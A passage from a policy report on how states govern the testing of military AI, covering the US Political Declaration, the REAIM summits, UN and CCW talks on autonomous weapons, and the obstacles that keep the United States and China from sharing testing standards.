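Governments have also discussed military AI in four wider settings: a US-led declaration, the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, the UN General Assembly, and talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts certain weapons.

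| Agreement | Support | Notable states outside it | Legally binding | Outside checks on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states | China, Russia, India | No | None |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | 45 states by mid-2026 | United States, China, Russia, India | No | None |
| First General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | A large majority | Russia and North Korea voted against | No | None |
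| CCW experts' report, 2026 | Consensus | None blocked it | No | None |

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. States that endorse it commit to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of military AI for well-defined uses, throughout each system's life. If a system keeps learning, they should also make sure its critical safety features have not got worse, for instance by monitoring it. Under the declaration, each government decides what counts as rigorous. In 2024 the endorsing states set up a working group on assurance, which does not seem to have published a common test method.

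### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which bring together governments, companies and researchers. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, traces the summits' declining support. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the document from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the document from the third, in A Coruña in February 2026.

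Counts of the third document's signatories vary because countries kept joining. Geopolitechs reported 35 signatories among the 85 countries attending, and RSIS counted 40 later that month. The list published with REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45, including Britain, Japan, Ukraine and Pakistan.

The declaration, "Pathways to Action", is more specific about testing than the Political Declaration. REAIM invites states to "promote robust testing, evaluation, validation and verification" and to write requirements for it into their policies, doctrine and purchasing. It says states should certify systems where appropriate, with requirements in proportion to the benefits and risks, and link each system to the specific uses they have tested it for.

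For the drone in the earlier examples, this could mean a certificate that covers spotting vehicles in the desert but not in the forest. A commander who moved the drone to a forest would at least know that it wasn't approved for use there. The declaration also calls for a system's future users to take part in its testing, and for audit trails and incident reports throughout the system's life.

Its proposals on sharing are weaker. States may exchange their policies and their methods for legal review and risk assessment, if national security allows. They may also explore visits to one another's facilities. The list of information to share leaves out test results, as does practice T in the experts' white paper.

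RSIS found that the declaration reflects only two of the five core recommendations made by a global commission that the REAIM process had set up. States left out a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts, which could have helped countries that lack testers of their own.

### Why the United States and China stayed out

The United States does not appear to have published its reasons for refusing to join the 2026 declaration. The wording on testing is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, because the Pentagon's own rules already require more and the United States had written a similar commitment into the Political Declaration, although under a different administration. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy lists testing among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, which suggests less enthusiasm for new commitments, but no official statement seems to connect the strategy with the decision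 in A Coruña.

The Chinese foreign ministry's published account of its delegation's position, translated by Geopolitechs, does not directly explain the refusal either. Li Chijiang, who led the delegation, urged countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage" and supported a leading role for the United Nations, with standards based on broad consensus. China may therefore have objected to the forum as well as the text. Consistent with this, it later welcomed the experts' report on autonomous weapons that all parties to the UN talks had accepted.

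Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, thinks China found the principles vague and feared they would preserve Western countries' lead, while the United States wanted to keep its freedom to develop and deploy AI quickly and did not want to write rules with China. These explanations are a journalist's interpretations, and those about the United States come from a rival country's press. Jin also describes the American decision as a refusal to accept binding rules, but the declaration was voluntary.

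### The General Assembly and the Geneva exchanges

The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the General Assembly's two resolutions on military AI. The first, in December 2024, asked governments for their views, which led to the Chinese and Russian submissions of 2025 described earlier. The second, Resolution 80/58, followed in 2025. Both are recommendations, and neither provides for inspectors.

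Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, explains that the second resolution reaffirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, including during evaluation, testing, sale and procurement. This makes it harder to treat testing as a purely technical matter that lawyers can ignore until a weapon is finished. But the resolution does not specify any test, so two states could both accept it and test the same drone in different ways.

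The second resolution also called for three days of informal exchanges, which took place in Geneva in June 2026 and involved no negotiations. Argüello, of the NPSGlobal Foundation, told the meeting that states can benefit from certain common practices without trusting one another. Argüello compares the problem with nuclear safety, where countries invite foreign experts to review how they work without necessarily disclosing secrets. Armed forces could similarly invite reviewers to examine how they plan a test and record its results, using an invented or old weapon as the example.

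### What smaller states asked for

Most countries will buy military AI from abroad. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, heard from many of them in five regional consultations in 2025, before the A Coruña summit. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that many participants lacked the staff, money and digital infrastructure to manage the risks. They worried about depending on foreign products that did not suit local conditions, and about biases from training data collected elsewhere.

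They asked for several kinds of help that would make it easier to test what they buy:

- training designed for buyers
- a transfer of knowledge from the developer during and after a sale
- local computing capacity and data storage
- regional centres of excellence, which many participants from West Asia and the Middle East wanted to connect in a network.

Some participants questioned who would provide such programmes while international aid was being cut. Afina's summary shows which concerns recurred, but it rarely names the states behind each view, so readers cannot tell which government would pay for a solution.

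Sharing test data would be a fairly inexpensive first step. Suppose five neighbouring countries with similar terrain each collect 120 independent, labelled images of vehicles. If a recogniser made no mistakes on one country's images, testers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 2.5%. If it made no mistakes on all 600, that figure would fall to about 0.5%. The countries would have to keep the images secret from sellers and check that their terrain was in fact similar.

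A buyer also needs the right to keep testing after the sale. Argüello recommends that governments examine whether a supplier can update the software remotely, what data it can see, and whether the contract allows audits. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists an event at which the research institute SIPRI presented a report on military procurement. The event notice describes procurement as the point when buyers set requirements for how people will work with a system and carry out assurance.

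Argüello wants international cooperation to build countries' ability to evaluate and supervise AI before giving them access to sensitive systems. This would protect buyers from products they cannot judge. But governments facing armed groups that already use AI may not welcome this approach and may prefer to receive the equipment and training together. Armed groups' use of AI was a major concern among African participants in the UNIDIR consultations.

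### The talks on autonomous weapons

Of the four processes, only the CCW talks could lead directly to binding rules. They are also narrower, because the experts' group deals with lethal autonomous weapons, so its text would not cover most decision-support systems, such as Maven.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft the group was using in December 2025, has one short passage on testing. Under the draft, states should make sure they understand a weapon's capabilities and limits by "conducting testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations" of its use in operations. They should also take steps to reduce automation bias and bias in data. The draft does not require live trials, independent testers or a minimum result.

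Another provision, which may matter more, prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. A commander probably could not anticipate the effects of a learned model without good test results. A state that took this provision seriously would therefore have to test its weapons in the conditions where it meant to use them, even though the draft's passage on testing says only "should".

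Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, objects that realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. The warning is fair, but it also applies to most target recognisers, even though they are deterministic in that the same input always gives the same output.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result at a preparatory meeting the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, so the final passage on testing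 may differ from the December draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also judged that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

States that joined the consensus also differed over what they had accepted. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Its view matters to buyers because it makes and exports armed drones. Without the training data, a buyer would find it harder to check for poisoning or for overlap with its own test images.

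The chair also clarified that the report's description covers weapons that search for any member of a class of targets. It appears to exclude weapons that attack a particular formation chosen by the people planning the attack. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction in Directive 3000.09, which could make it easier for American testers to apply the text if the United States ever accepts it as binding.

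The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do next. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the call for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing humanitarian law was enough. Since the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, either country could block the proposal.

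Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold, who supports a treaty, calls the result a setback, while the Swiss president of the conference defended it as a significant step forward.

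The experts' group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. States reportedly disagreed more about legal force and prohibitions than about testing, so a general duty to test might survive. Detailed testing standards are less likely, because Russia told the September meeting that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

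Løvold thinks countries that want firm rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. They could then require independent tests or shared results without Russian or American consent, but a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

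## Why rival states do not share testing standards: the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China joined the A Coruña declaration. Experts from the two countries have discussed military AI for years, however, and their leaders talked about AI at three meetings in 2026. These contacts have produced glossaries, a statement on nuclear weapons and plans for a channel to report incidents, but they do not appear to have led either government to share its weapons-testing standards, methods or results.

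### The unofficial talks and their glossaries

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began their track 2 dialogue in October 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written shortly before the first official talks in 2024, describes regular meetings in neutral countries. By then the participants agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also agreed that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Two armies could accept all these principles and still test the same drone very differently.

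The participants also realised that each side needed to know exactly what the other meant. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including autonomous weapons systems and lethality. They compared definitions that their governments' agencies had already published instead of writing shared ones. The American experts' glossary, Brookings (2024), came out that August and had gained ten more terms by January 2026. The Chinese experts publish theirs separately.

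The American glossary has no entry for testing or validation, although several definitions mention testing. For example, one condition in the definition of meaningful human control is that a weapon's makers have designed and tested it to ensure effective control. Under "trustworthy AI", the experts quote a warning that defining trustworthiness in testable ways "remains a work in progress".

R. David Edelman, an American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". This deniability makes sensitive subjects easier to discuss, but it also means that the experts' agreements don't bind either army.

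### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

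The governments also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the talks' outcomes modest.

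In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and the statement included no way to verify compliance. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration.

Presidents Trump and Xi revived the official talks in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). In September, official teams discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The leaders met again in Washington a few days later. They agreed to set up the incident channel and hold an AI dialogue in November, and China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign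 a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

The closest either government has come to proposing an exchange on testing was a speech on 10 November by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was referring to advanced AI models in general, not to weapons. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list testing.

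Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, gives Bessent's account of the agreement. Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. If a commander approved an air campaign and the drones then chose their own targets, that would satisfy the second commitment but probably not the first. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

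### Test results show an enemy where to hide

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to sharing results. Suppose a drone's target recogniser finds 95% of tanks in the open but only 40% of those under a certain kind of netting. If the enemy keeps a tenth of its tanks under such nets, the drones will find about 90% of them. If the enemy learns the two figures from one line of a leaked test report and covers 80% of its tanks, drones running the same software will find only 51%, a loss of more than two-fifths of the army's detections.

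An enemy at war would probably try netting even without the disclosure, and might notice that it worked. The disclosure does more damage in peacetime, when a rival has no combat losses to learn from and has plenty of time to buy nets. Retraining the recogniser may remove the weakness, but the army cannot count on that.

Sharing detailed test results is dangerous, but that does not explain why the two governments have not compared their testing procedures. The Pentagon has already published many of its own.

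### Software can change after an inspection

Suppose Chinese inspectors watch the recognition software used on American drones complete 299 trials without an error, and engineers replace it with a new version the next morning. The inspectors now have evidence only about the old version, and they cannot detect the change by looking at the outside of a drone.

Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the drones' software, which is a short code calculated from the file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so inspectors could later recalculate it on drones in service and compare the two. If 50 of 1,000 drones carried different software, inspectors would have to check 57 random drones for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50.

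Inspectors would also need to read each drone's memory with their own equipment, because a dishonest owner could program the drone to report the right code while running something else. An inspector with that much access might be able to copy the model, so even an honest owner would have good reason to refuse. An honest army that retrained its recogniser every week would also fail the comparison every week.

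Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, sees a more basic difficulty in verifying an agreement. In a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange between American and Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, he writes that an outsider can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not, and that the same software may run on both military and civilian networks. Inspectors would therefore struggle even to list what to inspect. He adds that the openness needed to check an agreement may create security weaknesses or fears of espionage.

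This obstacle almost rules out any agreement that limits how often a rival's software may fail. It matters much less for an exchange of testing methods, because a state can judge for itself whether a method is sound.

### The same words can cover different weapons

The American glossary takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from the Pentagon. In its 2022 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, China listed five features of the weapons it considered unacceptable, including the absence of human control throughout the task, no way to stop the weapon, and an ability to learn beyond what people expect.

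A drone that chooses and attacks its own targets but obeys an order to return is autonomous by the American definition. It lacks at least one feature on the Chinese list. If the two governments promised to test "autonomous weapons" with special care, the United States might include this drone while China left it out, and each could accuse the other of cheating.

The new incident channel has a similar problem. The White House text refers to "SI incidents", meaning super intelligence, and the Chinese text to "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The two texts may mean the same thing, since the Trump administration generally uses "super intelligence" as another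 name for AI. An officer deciding whether to report a drone's mistake would still need a clearer term.

This is the easiest obstacle to reduce, and the glossaries have already begun to reduce it. Progress will be slower where a government benefits from its definition, because a better translation will not remove that benefit. For example, a state that counts fewer of its weapons as autonomous has fewer to restrict.

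### Each side fears that caution will cost it an advantage

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy (CISS), describes the rivalry over AI as a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing for CISS, thinks the problem is worse because each country also hopes to use AI to change the military balance in its favour. Qi warns that the two could win the race and still end up less secure.

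A simple game shows how this might discourage testing. Each state either tests its weapons fully or fields them early. The table gives one state's score, where a higher number is better for that state.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| State tests fully | 3 | 1 |
| State fields early | 4 | 2 |

The state scores one point more by fielding early, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both field early and score 2, although each would score 3 if both tested. Learning about each other's test procedures would not change this, because each would field early even if it were sure the other was testing.

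But the scores in the table hold only if untested weapons work well enough to give an advantage. If they often miss or hit friendly troops, fielding early against a careful rival might score 2.5 instead of 4. The state then does better by doing whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is testing or fielding early.

Even then, an announcement is weak evidence. A state that planned to field its weapons early would still want its rival to test carefully, so it would also claim to be testing fully. The rival needs evidence that would be hard to fake, such as test ranges and staff it can observe itself.

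Armies differ in how they weigh the benefits of testing against the risk of delay. The Pentagon first ordered its services to test autonomous weapons in 2012 without waiting for China to promise the same, which suggests that it saw testing as useful in itself. More recently, Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is the greater risk. According to The Straits Times, Trump told reporters in September that new guardrails might endanger American leadership. Fear of falling behind is therefore an obstacle to shared standards, but its strength depends partly on how much officials think testing improves a weapon.

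### Better tests may improve a rival's weapons

Testing helps engineers find and fix faults, so sharing test methods could make a rival's weapons more effective. No American general would want to answer to Congress for that. If American experts taught the Chinese armed forces how to test target-recognition systems in forests, Chinese drones might mistake fewer tractors for tanks, but they might also hit more American tanks.

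Some knowledge about testing mainly prevents accidents. A drone that loses its radio link near a foreign ship should turn away, and each navy benefits if the other knows how to test for this. Other knowledge, such as how to find out which kinds of camouflage defeat a target-recognition system, mainly helps a weapon find its target. Much of it does both. For example, a test that helps developers stop a system from confusing ambulances with troop carriers protects the wounded and also reduces the number of missiles wasted on the wrong vehicles.

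How much a rival gains also depends on what it already knows. Chinese engineers can read the Pentagon's 140-page guidebook on testing AI, and Chinese companies sell tools for attacking AI models. Discussing the guidebook with them would probably add little to their weapons, whereas giving them thousands of labelled combat images would add much more. Chinese specialists have complained in print that their country lacks standards for testing intelligent weapons, so China might gain more than the United States from an exchange of methods. It would also have less to offer in return, unless its testers have made unpublished progress.

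### What could be shared, and what it gives away

In practices R to U, the experts' white paper asks governments to discuss what they have learned, investigate serious accidents and publish procedures. Kahl makes a similar proposal for the United States and China. They could exchange their principles for testing AI and their methods of documenting tests, but "not code", and draw up a joint list of the ways systems fail. They could also notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and share the safety lessons afterwards.

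The table sorts the possibilities for the recogniser, roughly from the least revealing to the most.

| What a state shares | Example | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Testers repeat the trials before drones move to new terrain | Very little |
| Incident categories | Wrong target, lost radio link, attack after a stop order | Very little |
| Test methods | How to choose scenes, plant mistakes and count errors | Help in improving its own weapons |
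| Test data | Labelled images of vehicles under trees | The camera's abilities, and images for training or for designing decoys |
| Results | The recogniser finds 40% of tanks under netting | A way to hide |

Even general statements about testing can reveal more than an army intends. A list of test terrains that included mangroves and beaches might reveal where the army expects to fight. If the army announced that its recogniser had passed in desert, forest and snow, a rival could guess that it had failed in cities or had not been tested there.

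The two countries could compare methods without revealing anything about a real weapon. Organisers could invent a vehicle recogniser, make up 1,000 test results for it, and give both sides the same table. Each side would calculate the error rate and explain whether the system should pass. As in the earlier example, one side might report 2.1% and the other 7% because only one counts missed vehicles. The exercise would take an afternoon and be more informative than another agreement that weapons should be reliable.

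Incident reports could be just as limited. Qi suggests a short template covering when the incident happened, what it affected, how confident the sender is about the cause, any signs of deception, and what the sender has done to contain it. The two states would use the channel to establish whether an anomaly was real and whether it was spreading, not to settle who was to blame.

One side might first report that a drone using the recogniser attacked the wrong vessel at 02:10, that the cause is unknown, and that it has grounded its drones. The other side could verify the grounding by watching the drones, without needing to know how often the recogniser fails in fog. According to EconoTimes, the channel currently has no public rules on who staffs it, which incidents to report or what should happen after an alert.

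### Two Cold War precedents

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea, and some of the ships collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow in May 1972, required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their manoeuvres and avoid simulating attacks on its ships. The two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

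The agreement did not limit any weapon or require any inspection. It helped make dangerous encounters less common but did not end them. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea after a dispute over whether the American ships had the right to sail there.

A captain could see whether a foreign destroyer had come too close and photograph it as evidence for the annual meeting. The same approach would work for some drones. If the United States and China agreed to keep armed drones at least 500 metres from each other's ships, either navy could measure the distance with radar, whatever software the drone was using.

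The comparison does not hold for testing standards because testing takes place long before an encounter and out of the other state's sight. A state that sees a rival's drone keep its distance on 50 patrols cannot tell whether the drone passed thousands of careful trials or none. Sailors can also question another ship's captain by radio, but they cannot get a reply from a drone that has lost its link.

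The second precedent involved much closer inspection. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, first in Nevada in August and then at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September.

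The American scientists used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists could calculate the explosion's yield from how fast the cable shortened, without learning the bomb's design. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after its signature.

Joint measurement of nuclear explosions seems a useful but imperfect model for a joint AI test. An explosion has a single yield, but a recogniser's error rate varies with each combination of terrain, weather and camouflage, so whoever chooses the test scenes largely decides the result. Yield was also less sensitive than the bomb's design, so scientists could measure it without revealing the design, whereas a recogniser's performance is much of what a state needs to keep secret.

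Scientists could also measure each later nuclear test, on site or with distant seismometers, but no instrument can measure from abroad how often an AI recognition system mislabels trucks. A joint test would show only how one version performed on the day of the test.

The experiment is still a useful precedent for sharing methods. Rivals with thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other agreed on a measurement method before they brought the treaty into force. American and Chinese testers could run a similar experiment on an obsolete recogniser that neither army uses. They would learn whether they can run a trial together and agree on the score, but nothing about the weapons in service.

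### Whether an exchange on testing is worth having

Supporters think testing is the most achievable place to start cooperating because it is technical, both militaries already have reasons to do it, and neither has to give up a weapon. Kahl includes an exchange of testing principles among the steps to explore as the two countries look for "no-regrets" measures, meaning those worth taking even if relations stay bad. Edelman argues that the two countries can work together out of mutual interest, even without mutual trust. Qi sees room for "limited and localized sharing of testing and validation practices", though perhaps only in the future.

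Other Chinese experts would begin with subjects less closely tied to combat. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre advises the governments to build on principles they already share, such as human control of nuclear weapons, instead of "rushing into substantive military dialogues", and sees more room for cooperation on civilian AI. In the earlier exchange with Sisson, Xiao similarly recommends starting with low-sensitivity subjects, including safety principles and best practices. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

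Sceptics reply that a promise nobody can check is worth little, because it restrains only the states that keep it. It could do harm if a commander relied on it, for instance by letting passenger aircraft fly near a rival's drones because the rival had promised to test them. Sun's own argument about human control supports the sceptics. Sun wrote that a state must be able to demonstrate such control, because in many systems the human role amounts to formal approval. A state that claims to have tested a weapon must likewise be able to demonstrate that it did.

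The sceptics are right to distrust promises of performance. If China declared that its recognition systems made errors in fewer than 1% of cases, the Pentagon would have no good reason to believe it, nor would China have good reason to believe the same claim from the United States. The objection is much weaker against measures that remain useful when the other side is dishonest, such as a common way of counting errors, which lets each side check the arithmetic, or a shared list of incident categories. A state may still lie about a particular incident, but the other side will understand the claim and can compare it with its own radar records.

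Supporters can therefore make a good case for a small exchange, but it would not prove that either army tests its weapons well. The incident channel would be a practical place to begin, since the governments have already agreed to create it but have not decided what it is for. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who expected the first talks to deal with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. For military use, officials could start with the harder question of whether a drone attack on the wrong boat counts as an AI incident.
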